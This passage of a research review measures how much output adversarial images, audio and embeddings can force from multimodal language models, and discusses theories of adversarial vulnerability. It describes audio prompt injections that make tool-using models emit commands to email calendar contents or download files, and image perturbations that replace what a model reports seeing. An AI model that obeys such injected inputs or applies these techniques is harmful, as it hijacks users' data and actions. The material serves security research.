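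The attacks differed more when the same image came with a different question. On InternVL-2.5, VMA's success rate fell from 94% on the original question to 3.5% on rephrased versions and 0.1% on unrelated ones, while the new attack's stayed at 97% and 96%. The new attack also optimizes the image so that the model puts more attention on image vectors than on the question while writing the answer. With one short refusal as the target output, the new attack's success rate on unrelated questions rose from 74% at 4/255 to 93% at 8/255 and 99.6% at 16/255.

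*Attention Hijacking* tested longer outputs with sequences of 20 to 100 random words, apparently taken from a single list of common English words. Exact reproduction on the original question stayed above 90% for targets of up to 60 words, then declined. It fell more steeply on unrelated questions. Some attacks still reproduced all 100 words.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an image can dictate text the model could not have predicted. If each word carries 10 to 17 bits, 60 words take about 600 to 1,000 bits. Even in a small 224 by 224 image, that is less than 0.01 bits per pixel value, and the figure would be lower for larger images. Kuratov and colleagues measured an average information gain of about 4,500 bits from a single free embedding in Llama-3.1-8B. But their test used teacher forcing and up to 5,000 optimization steps, whereas the image attack used 300 steps and had to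 reproduce the text without teacher forcing. A longer search might therefore let an image dictate much more text. The image test also covered many pictures but apparently only one sequence of words, so it provides little evidence of how freely an attacker can choose the text.

An attacker can force a very long output without dictating its wording, by controlling only when the text ends. With image perturbations of at most 4/255, VMA could stop models from ending their answers, and over 70% of the outputs reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

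### Does control grow with the number of pixels?

In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing how control varies with pixel count. They optimized a universal perturbation, one fixed change that works on many images, so that the output depended on what each image showed. Pictures of trucks might trigger one chosen word and pictures of mountains another. The attacker could change only a border or four corner squares, and they tested the attack on new pictures from the same classes.

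With a border 6 pixels wide, the perturbation made Qwen2.5-VL-7B give the right target 93% of the time for two targets, 77% for three, 61% for four, 66% for five and 31% for nine. Multiplying each rate by the number of targets gives the average number of classes under control, which ranged only from 1.9 to 3.3. Adding targets mostly lowered the success rate while the number of classes under control stayed similar.

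Li and colleagues also varied the size and shape of the altered region. The table shows success on new pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The pixel counts are based on their 300 by 300 pixel images.

| Altered region | Pixels | 2 targets | 4 targets | 6 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners, 20 × 20 each | 1,600 | 98% | 43% | 37% | 0% |
| Corners, 30 × 30 each | 3,600 | 90% | 79% | 57% | 33% |
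| Border, 4 wide | 4,736 | 63% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Corners, 40 × 40 each | 6,400 | 98% | 86% | 86% | 58% |
| Border, 6 wide | 7,056 | 93% | 61% | 53% | 26% |
| Border, 8 wide | 9,344 | 100% | 84% | 60% | 43% |

For either shape, more pixels generally gave more control. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a perturbation has a limited information capacity. But the largest corners beat the widest border at six and eight targets, even though they had only about two-thirds as many pixels. This may be because the encoder processes the image in patches. A thin border covers only part of each patch it touches, while a large corner square can fill several patches completely.

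The score probably dropped to 0% at eight targets because the search failed. The same drop occurred on LLaVA, where perturbing the same small corners had scored 61% with six targets. If those six were among the eight, reusing the six-target perturbation would have scored about 46%. Both models scored 0% even on the pictures used for optimization. On InternVL3, perturbing the same corners still scored 49% with eight targets.

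The optimizer also had a large effect elsewhere. With the 6-pixel border and five targets, the method from *Image Hijacks* succeeded 3% of the time on Qwen and 11% on LLaVA, compared with 66% and 63% for the new method. The difference was small on InternVL3, at 76% compared with 80%.

Lengthening the targets was easier than adding more of them. With two targets of 15 words each, success was 78% on Qwen and 83% on InternVL3. With five targets of four words each, fewer words in total, success averaged 54% across the three models. Fort's linear rule does not distinguish between longer targets and additional ones, but it assumes random tokens, while these targets were coherent text that the model could partly predict.

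Li and colleagues offer another reason why several targets are difficult. Suppose that two images x_i and x_j must lead to different outputs, and that z_i and z_j are encoder vectors that would produce those outputs. One perturbation can serve both images only if

‖z_i − z_j‖ ≤ L ‖x_i − x_j‖,

where L is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch a small difference between two inputs. If the images are nearly identical and the required vectors lie far apart, no perturbation will work, however many pixels the attacker controls. Average success was 62% for five targets on frames from the same driving video, a little lower than for unrelated object classes. A shortage of training images explains part of this, since InternVL3 scored 100% on the training frames but only 61% on new ones.

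### Adding a new meaning and removing the old one

An attacker who wants to change what the model reports about an image has to insert something false and remove what is really there. Zhang and colleagues measured insertion and removal separately on 469 pairs of images. In the table, "confirmed" means the model said the false object was present, and full replacement means it also named that object as the main one and denied that the real one was present.

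| Budget | Qwen3-VL, confirmed | Qwen3-VL, full replacement | Qwen2.5-VL, confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

In 42% of cases at 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the false object but failed at least one of the other two tests. The model often blended both images into one plausible scene. In one example that counted as a full replacement, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original photograph of a dog.

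An attack can make a model deny the real object in an image without making it name the false one. When Zhang and colleagues adapted PA-Attack to replace one object with another, the model denied the real object 7.5% of the time at 4/255 and 31% at 16/255, but it almost never named the false one.

The false object came from a list of 102 categories, so specifying it takes fewer than 7 bits. The hard part is moving all of the image's vectors far enough with very small pixel changes. The attack needed even smaller changes on video. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, it made Qwen3-VL confirm the false content in 70% of the videos and fully replaced the original in 36%, while the same limit almost never allowed full replacement on still images. The number of sampled frames made little difference, perhaps because each extra frame gives the attacker more pixels to alter but also more vectors to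 move. The videos and images came from different datasets, which could account for some of the gap.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, scored all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its scores against human judgments. They also report that the attack did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps, so the rates may not carry over to other model designs.

### Where is control lost between the pixels and the text?

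For a 448 by 448 image, Qwen2.5-VL passes 917,504 numbers to the language model. If an attacker could set all of them freely, and each controlled as much output as a number in Fort's experiments, the numbers would, by a rough estimate, determine at least 300,000 bits of output. The random-word test showed about 1,000 bits at most, on a different model. The linear rule may not hold for so many vectors, and nobody has searched for an image's maximum output as Tarasov and colleagues did for one embedding. The encoder must still account for some of the gap, because pixels can produce only some of the possible vectors.

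*Image Hijacks* gives an example of this limit. Earlier researchers tried to make an image's vectors match the embedding of a written instruction, but could not get them close enough to affect the model's behavior, and *Image Hijacks* informally confirmed this. Zhang and colleagues had more success pulling an image's vectors toward those of another image, a target the encoder can certainly produce.

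*Attention Hijacking* comes closest to directly comparing the two channels. With the simplest optimizer, vectors added to the question forced the target every time on the original query and 91% of the time with unrelated images. Pixel changes within 16/255 succeeded 92% of the time on the original query but only 15% with unrelated questions. The 91% and 15% figures are not strictly comparable, because the first test changed the image and the second changed the question.

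The language model can also reduce an image's effect. When *Attention Hijacking* removed the part of its method that directs attention to the image, the attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 14% on unrelated questions but stayed at 100% on the original question. The influence of a new question was usually enough to prevent the image from forcing the target output.

How developers train the model may also matter. When Li and colleagues tested their perturbations with new prompts, average success was 84% on Qwen and InternVL3 but only 14% on LLaVA. They suggest that training the encoder and language model together makes the language model more sensitive to changes in the image. LLaVA's developers instead kept the encoder fixed. In *Attention Hijacking*, however, success rates on unrelated questions were nearly the same for LLaVA (67%) and Qwen2.5-VL (66%), so the explanation does not hold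 across attacks.

Arokiaraj and colleagues argue that the language model determines whether the attack succeeds. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." and estimated how highly the model ranked "coconut" at each stage. At the encoder's output, the attack raised the word by 5,724 places for the 38 images that produced it and by 3,619 for images they classed as resistant. By the last layer of the language model, the word was 3,754 places higher than normal for the first group but 1,580 places lower for the second. The groups' rankings diverged around layers 15 to 18 of the language model's 28.

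The way the researchers formed the groups weakens this argument. They counted an image as resistant if the first stage of the attack, which targeted only the encoder, did not reduce its loss enough. The encoder therefore helped to separate the groups before the language model was involved. The measurements are also correlational, because the researchers could not alter the layers in question to see whether the outcome changed.

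The fixed barrier they propose for "coconut" is also doubtful. Their attack lowered the probability of even the first target token, "A", which suggests the attack was poorly optimized. On the same model and with the same 16/255 budget, *Attention Hijacking* forced exact sentences of up to 17 words in about 90% of cases. If there is a barrier, it must be specific to that phrase or that attack.

Simple image statistics do not predict which pictures are vulnerable. Arokiaraj and colleagues found that a measure of object texture, which predicts vulnerability in older image classifiers, barely correlated with the first-stage loss (r = −0.05). A picture's subject seemed to matter more. Between half and two-thirds of the truck and train pictures were susceptible, but none of the bird or bed pictures were.

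## How much output can a sound recording dictate?

An attacker who controls a recording can usually set 16,000 sample values per second of sound. The fastest anyone has dictated text this way is about 50 characters per second, on a speech recognizer in 2018. Researchers have since forced language models that take speech directly to output short commands and single sentences, but they have not looked for the maximum.

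### Why output per second is the natural unit

Unlike a fixed-size image, a recording can last seconds or hours, so an attacker's total output means little unless we know how much sound they controlled. The model compresses the sound into vectors at a fixed rate. Many of the attacks below target Qwen2-Audio, which uses the encoder from OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) gives this encoder's output as 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers. Whisper's input window is 30 seconds long, so each second becomes 25 vectors.

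Because a recording extends over time, attackers can also add a sound before someone's speech without changing the speech itself, an option they lack with images. But a sound played in a room can reach the microphone at any moment, so it may have to work without being aligned with the speech. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes an earlier attack, AdvPulse, whose sounds lasted less than a second and worked at arbitrary times. AdvPulse targeted only systems that recognize speakers or classify spoken commands, which choose from a short list of outputs.

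### Fifty characters per second

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a recognizer that splits sound into 50 frames a second. For each frame, it computes probabilities for the 26 letters, a space and a blank. It then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks. Each frame therefore adds at most one character, which limits the output to 50 characters a second.

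Carlini and Wagner's main test used 100 recordings with ten false transcripts each, and every attack produced its transcript exactly. On average, the added sound peaked at 31 decibels (dB) below the recording's peak, or about 3% of its height. They also reached the maximum of 50 characters a second, but the added sound had to be louder, at 18 dB below the recording, or about 13% of its height.

If the attacker can freely choose each character from 27 options, it carries log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. The rest is arithmetic:

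50 characters × 4.75 bits = 238 bits per second

238 bits ÷ 16,000 samples = 0.015 bits per sample.

This is close to the 0.01 bits per pixel in Fort's attack on an image classifier. At 16 bits per sample, the attack resistance (χ) is about 1,080, compared with 15 to 49 for Fort's embedding attacks.

The assumption that every character can be chosen freely is slightly wrong even for random text. DeepSpeech merges repeated characters, so a transcript at the full rate can't contain double letters, which lowers the total to 235 bits per second. The error is larger if the targets were ordinary English, which carries roughly one to two bits per character. The attack would then control only 0.003 to 0.006 bits per sample. However, the limit of 50 characters per second comes from the recognizer's output format, so the same samples might control more output in a different model.

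A year later, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) hid the changes where louder sounds mask them. Listeners could hardly notice the changes, and the attacks still produced every full-sentence target.

### Silencing a model takes few bits

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) optimized a 0.64-second sound for each of eight versions of Whisper to stop the model from transcribing whatever follows. Each sound contains 10,240 samples, none larger than 2% of full scale. The sounds silenced the models on 97.8% to 99.7% of new recordings, whose transcripts averaged nearly 18 words without the attack. The attack failed mostly on longer speech, and even then it shortened the transcript.

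This attack is very disruptive, but the attacker specifies very little output. The sound only has to make Whisper's first token the special one that ends the text, and the model then stops. If the attacker could force any token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, that would be 15.6 bits of control, or 0.0015 bits per sample. But the experiment shows control over only one token, so the attacker can only choose between silencing the model and leaving it alone, which is one bit. That token is probably easy to force. Carlini and Wagner could silence any phrase with an added sound more than 45 dB below the recording, much quieter than they needed for a chosen transcript.

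In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on two language models that accept speech input and varied the length of the added sound. The table shows how often the model wrote nothing. Beam search, unlike greedy decoding, compares several possible continuations.

| Length of added sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
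|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Longer sounds made the attack more reliable, but every row used the same target output, so the table doesn't show whether longer sounds could also dictate more text. Granite-Speech was more resistant under beam search partly because its default settings favor longer outputs.

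Other universal sounds control what the model does with the speech. Adding a 3.2-second sound to the start of a recording made Qwen2-Audio transcribe the speech in English when the prompt asked for a French translation. The transcripts had a word error rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when the prompt asked for a transcript. Another sound silenced the model for 92% of recordings of women but 15% of recordings of men. The outputs can be long, but their words come from the speaker rather than the attacker. As with images, attackers can also try to keep a model generating until it reaches its maximum length, which was the goal in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026).

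### Dictating sentences to language models

Sadasivan and colleagues tried to make Qwen2-Audio write exact commands using only noise and an empty text prompt. They tested three commands, with noise lasting two or four seconds and limited to 1% or 10% of full scale. Every combination succeeded in all ten outputs. The longest command, "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events", has 35 characters, so two seconds of noise dictated about 18 characters a second. At 10 to 17 bits per word, its six words carry at most about 100 bits, or 0.003 bits per sample. The true limit must be higher, since even the shortest and quietest noise never failed.

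The attacker's task is harder when the model also receives instructions from a user. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested altered 15-second recordings with user instructions not used during optimization. Across 13 models, the exact target sentence appeared in 89% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the type of target. On three models that can use tools, a 69-character instruction to read a calendar and email its contents appeared in 85% to 95% of outputs, and a command of about 80 characters to download a file appeared in 85% to 100%.

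Chen and colleagues shaped their changes to sound like the echo of a room. They report distortion about 29 dB below the recording, but they measured it against a version that already had ordinary echo, so the figure leaves out the most audible part of the change.

Controlling more sound also increased success. On Voxtral-Mini, exact success was at least 71% for every type of target with 7.5 seconds of sound and at least 87% with 10 seconds. Success was lower when the altered segment was part of a longer recording. On Gemma-3n, exact success with a 15-second segment fell from 100% in a one-minute recording to 66% in a ten-minute one. Lengthening the segment to 30 seconds raised the rate of the intended behavior in the ten-minute recording from 58% to 89%.

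SpeechGPT was the only model that resisted well, with exact success of 23% to 57%. It converts sound into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, while two other models with discrete audio tokens have over 16,300. Chen and colleagues attribute this resistance to the smaller search space, but the difference is small in bits, at 10 per token compared with 14. A more likely reason is that with a coarse vocabulary, a slightly altered sound often still maps to the same token.

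*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) varied the length of the target output while keeping the audio length fixed. The attacks altered 25-second music clips for Qwen2-Audio and had to survive compression with Opus, a common audio format. Attacks with targets of up to eight words succeeded on all three clips at bitrates of 24 kilobits per second or more. Success declined at 15 to 20 words and collapsed at 32.

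Three clips are too few to locate a limit. The optimization loss rose from 0.011 to 0.052 at 32 words. If that loss is a per-token average in natural-log units, the model still gave the correct tokens a probability of about 95% on average. The collapse may come from a few difficult tokens or from the compression, and a longer search might fix it.

The table gives an output rate that each experiment achieved reliably. The last row assumes six characters per word, including the space.

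| Experiment | Conditions | Audio | Target | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Speech recognizer, no other input | Any length | Maximum-rate transcript | 50 |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Noise and an empty prompt | 2 s | 35 characters | 17.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Unseen user instructions | 15 s | about 80 characters | about 5 |
| *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* | Compressed music | 25 s | 8 words | about 2 |

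The rates fall partly because the conditions get harder and partly because the later experiments used long recordings for short targets. Only Carlini and Wagner raised the rate to a known limit.

Some audio attacks produce much longer answers but give the attacker less choice over the wording. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025) first got the model to write a harmful response. They then hid that response in short spoken phrases, such as a question about the weather, by optimizing the sound to make the model reproduce it. A response the model wrote itself is easier to predict than text the attacker chose freely. They also counted similar responses as successes, so their average success rates of 60% to 78% don't measure how much exact text the sound controlled.

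As with images, an attacker may be able to impose a meaning without access to the language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) optimized a universal perturbation using only Qwen2-Audio's encoder and report consistently high success. Forcing exact text seems to depend more on the language model. Chen and colleagues played recordings made for Voxtral-Mini to a larger model with the same audio encoder but a different language model. The recordings caused the intended behavior in 37% to 65% of trials for most goals, but in only 14% when the model had to write a particular web link.

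### Does the effect survive playback?

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all distort the samples an attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner's attacks stopped working when played aloud. The added sound had to be about 10 dB louder, roughly three times the amplitude, just to survive artificial noise, and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. Qin and colleagues made attacks that survived realistic distortions, but only in simulation.

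Sadasivan and colleagues played four seconds of noise from a laptop and recorded it with a phone. Noise optimized without simulated distortion never worked. Adding random time shifts and background noise during optimization didn't help, but combining time shifts with randomly removed frequency bands raised success to 70%, and using all three raised it to 100%. These rates come from ten generated outputs per setting with one laptop and one phone, so they are weak evidence about other rooms or devices.

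Changing the recording's sample rate by 20% reduced the attack's success rate to zero, although the attack still worked when the original file was changed the same way. Compressing the recording with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, stopped the attack at every setting tested.

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) also required an exact transcript after a portable speaker played the recording to a laptop microphone. Giving more weight to keeping the attack inconspicuous unexpectedly made it more effective, but the search needed many more steps. With every simulated distortion included, 10,000 steps took just over two days.

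Disrupting speech recognition takes less precision than dictating its output. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played 100 altered English recordings through a loudspeaker to smartphones, and the recognizer's word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered recordings played the same way. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested injected instructions that overlapped with a user's speech. The instructions could still work across the range of distances tested, although distance generally weakened the signal.

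### The missing scaling experiment

No published study appears to have measured how the longest text an attacker can dictate grows with the length of the audio they control, as Fort did for the number of embeddings. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins used sound to bypass a model's safety training in *I am bad* (2025), and they note that it is unclear how to find the minimum number of optimized bits such an attack needs. Most of the experiments above vary the length of the audio or the target, but not both. Sadasivan and colleagues varied both, but their attack never failed in those tests, so the results don't show how the limit changes with duration.

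In an early study, Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while longer recordings made a given target easier to produce. The two effects roughly canceled out, as they would if output grew in proportion to duration, but the measurement was not statistically significant. Longer recordings also contain more speech sounds that the attacker can keep or silence to build the target, which could make it easier to produce without any increase in capacity.

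A proper test would use sequences of random tokens as targets and find the longest sequence that a recording can make the model reproduce exactly, without teacher forcing. It would do this for recordings lasting from a fraction of a second to half a minute, at several loudness limits, and continue each search until more steps stopped helping. Comparing encoders that emit different numbers of vectors per second would show whether control depends on the number of audio samples or the number of vectors. Researchers could also set the encoder's output vectors directly to measure how much control is lost before the sound reaches the language model.

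For Qwen2-Audio, those vectors contain 32,000 numbers per second of sound. At the rates Fort measured for embeddings, an attacker who could set those numbers freely could dictate more than 600 tokens per second. The best result so far on this model is six words from two seconds of sound. The encoder, the loudness limits and the choice of short targets probably each account for some of that gap.

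## Does the number of input dimensions explain the attacker's control?

One number in an embedding has let attackers control roughly 20 to 100 times as much output as one pixel value or audio sample, so the number of input values can't predict how much output an attack will control on a new type of input. It might still explain why attacks work at all. Fort's dimensional hypothesis is that models are vulnerable because attackers can vary many more input dimensions than they need to determine the output.

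### The argument and what the scaling laws test

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, but a classifier only has to choose one of ten labels. The hypothesis starts from this difference and assumes that the model gives a confident answer for almost every input, even those that look like noise, and that the inputs that produce each answer form a region that extends in almost every direction. If so, every image is close to inputs from all the other regions, and an attacker with access to the model's gradients can find them.

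Image classifiers offer little chance to test whether input size limits the attacker's control, because the input is always far larger than the output. A CIFAR-10 image holds 24,576 bits, while a label takes about 3.3. With a language model, Fort could lengthen the target output until the attacks stopped working. He found that the amount of output an attacker can control grows linearly with how many numbers the attacker sets, which is good evidence that the first depends on the second.

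The law doesn't test the rest of the argument. Fort put no limit on how far the embeddings could move, so his results don't show that a suitable input lies close to the original. He also points out that every successful attack controlled less than one output bit per input bit. The counting bound guarantees this for random targets, whatever makes the model vulnerable.

The theory's prediction for tokens was riskier. If control depends only on the number of bits, replacing a token in Pythia-70M should give 0.2% as much control as changing an embedding. Fort measured 0.5%, which is close for such a simple theory, but that figure depends on his weak token search.

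### How much of the input space does each answer fill?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the assumption about regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that the network assigns to c with high confidence, usually a probability above 0.9:

PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

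Here D is the number of color values. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples spread into, using the participation ratio:

d_PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is D if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all of it lies along a single line.

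| Network | Color values | Perceptual manifold | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A different estimate, based on the distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, which matches images to text, Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as a match if its similarity score reached 0.6, about twice what a photograph of a cat scores against "an image of a cat". The images that passed looked like noise. The manifold of images matching a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the manifold for a real description.

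To connect dimension with vulnerability, they model the manifold as a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in directions the ellipsoid doesn't extend into, and it shrinks steadily as d grows. For CIFAR-10, the total is about 500 when d is small, which is also the typical squared distance between two random images. Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 at full dimension. (The formula itself gives about 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

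High dimension alone doesn't produce this drop, because the manifold also has to be large. If the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions but an R of 1, the squared distance would still be about 470. Even a squared distance of 50 is far larger than in a normal attack, since changing every value by 8/255 gives only 3. The toy model shows how dimension can bring regions closer, but not why they are as close as attacks find them.

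### Do robust networks have smaller manifolds?

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the best available attacks with a budget of 8/255, ranged from 0% to over 70%. Although nobody had trained them for it, networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise lay further from those manifolds. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

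The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. For a few classes it was as low as 80 to 140, and some samples for those classes were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer. But the ratio doesn't change smoothly with robustness. One network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class.

This correlation is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks, because it partly results from the method. Random noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network needs only a tiny change before it labels noise a cat, the search stops almost at once and the samples keep the noise's high participation ratio. The high measured dimension and the short distance then both result from the network's sensitivity to small changes. Strictly speaking, every such manifold has full dimension, because a small enough change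 in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9.

The 0.9 threshold is also much stricter for robust networks, because they typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to images they classify correctly. A fairer test would be to train networks to have smaller manifolds without showing them any attacks, and then measure whether they became more robust.

### Do more pixels make attacks easier?

Some theorems imply that high dimension makes attacks unavoidable. They rely on the concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills a fixed share of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a result by Shafahi and colleagues for images with n color values. Suppose the attacker may make a mean squared change of γ per value, and the classifier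 assigns less than half of the space to the image's class. The probability that the classifier is already wrong or that a successful attack exists is then at least

1 − U e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)),

where U is the highest density that images of this class reach anywhere in the space. If U stays bounded, this probability approaches 1 as n grows, however small γ is.

Real images don't meet that condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how tightly the images in each class cluster, and found that U grows so fast with resolution that the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses a similar theorem for points on a sphere and concludes that the theorem alone probably doesn't explain practical attacks.

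More pixels did make attacks easier in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the same photographs to four resolutions, trained 192 networks, and measured the mean squared change per value needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400, depending on the dataset. But the number of values rose 39-fold, so the total squared change needed grew by a factor of roughly two to seven.

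Larger pictures also contain more detail, and each resolution had its own networks, so dimension wasn't the only difference. Classifiers built on CLIP give a cleaner comparison because they all used the same fixed encoder, with every picture resized to 224 × 224, and only a small network on top was retrained. Without any defense, the required change per value still fell by a factor of 6.5 to 26.

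Making the model output a chosen wrong label required changing the image only a little more than causing any error. Averaged over target labels, the mean squared change was two to four times as large. On two datasets this ratio shrank as resolution increased, but on the third it was slightly higher at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64.

### Linearity and fragile features

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to small changes. Suppose a score is the weighted sum Σ w_i x_i. An attacker who moves every input value by ε in the helpful direction raises the score by

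ε Σ |w_i|.

Each input contributes only a tiny amount to the change in output, but these amounts add up across all the inputs. This argument also depends on the number of dimensions, but it needs no assumption about how much of the input space each answer fills. Salvatore and colleagues object to this linear explanation because attacks that recompute the gradient many times beat single-step attacks. The extra steps would gain nothing against a truly linear model.

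Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the cause lies in the data. Ordinary images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. In their best-known experiment, they altered images to make a network assign them a wrong class, labeled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network learned to classify unaltered images correctly. The training labels looked wrong to a person, so the new network had apparently learned from the patterns the attack inserted.

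On this account, two networks with the same number of inputs can differ greatly in robustness because they may rely on different patterns. Salvatore and colleagues reply that robust networks do more than ignore particular patterns, since their whole manifolds shrink. But a network that stopped using most of its fragile patterns might well end up with smaller manifolds, so the shrinkage doesn't rule out this explanation.

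### Interference between features

More recent work looks at dimensions inside the network, where the problem is too few of them. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, which it can do by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has direction v_i (of length 1) and strength a_i, reading out feature j gives

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

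The sum is interference from other features. It stays small for ordinary inputs because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their contributions add up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had to decide which class had the most evidence in the input. When the networks had fewer internal dimensions than classes, the overlaps between the classes' internal representations predicted the best attack, and attacks found by gradient search closely matched the prediction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, although the attacker could still change every input value.

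That result counts against the simplest form of the dimensional hypothesis, because the attacker's freedom to vary the input was not enough. But the task was unusually easy, and a network with enough dimensions can solve it almost perfectly. In image classifiers, interference explained only some of the attacks. When a CIFAR-10 network had two dimensions before its output layer, the overlaps between classes correlated strongly (0.89) with the attacks' side effects on other classes' scores. With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is sufficient for vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary.

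*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, increasing superposition made networks more vulnerable, and training them against attacks reduced superposition. The paper also reinterprets the experiment with mislabeled images, suggesting that the inserted patterns may be interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

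Their evidence from ResNet18, a real classifier, is less direct because they couldn't change its superposition. Instead, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features. It reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, and they take this as a sign of less overlap between features. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the formula for such attacks does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

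*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports cases that contradict the simple version of this theory. Training against attacks cut the effective number of features by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but increased it by up to 100% on two-class tasks. Large networks with easy tasks became more robust while packing more features into the same layers.

The fragile-feature and interference explanations may also describe the same process. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training against attacks made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones, which also reduced superposition. However, the setup nearly guaranteed this result, because the attack could move the input by about five times the largest value any weak feature could take, so keeping those features could hardly have helped.

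### When a single pixel is enough

If attacks worked only because they combine thousands of tiny changes, an attacker with one pixel should fail. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker choose the position and color of one pixel, or five numbers in total. On three networks of that period, this caused errors on 23% to 35% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, it worked for 16% of images against AlexNet, an early classifier. (Their often-quoted rate of about 70% comes from a version of CIFAR-10 that includes images somebody had already blurred, rotated or damaged.)

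These attacks don't violate the counting bound. Choosing one of 1,024 positions takes 10 bits and choosing a color takes 24, so the attacker has 34 bits to select a label that takes 3.3 bits to specify. The search tried only about 40,000 of the 17 billion options for each target, so the true success rates could be higher.

They also fit the idea that an input the model misclassifies is always close to the original. Completely recoloring one pixel changes the image by a squared distance of at most 3, almost exactly the maximum for changing all 3,072 values by 8/255. Spreading the change across all the values works much better, since standard attacks at 8/255 left the undefended network in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison with a robust accuracy of 0%. Extra dimensions make success more likely, but attackers can sometimes succeed without them.

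### The same input size, different amounts of control

A harder problem for the hypothesis is that control can change a great deal while the attacker's input stays the same size.

| Attacker's input | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
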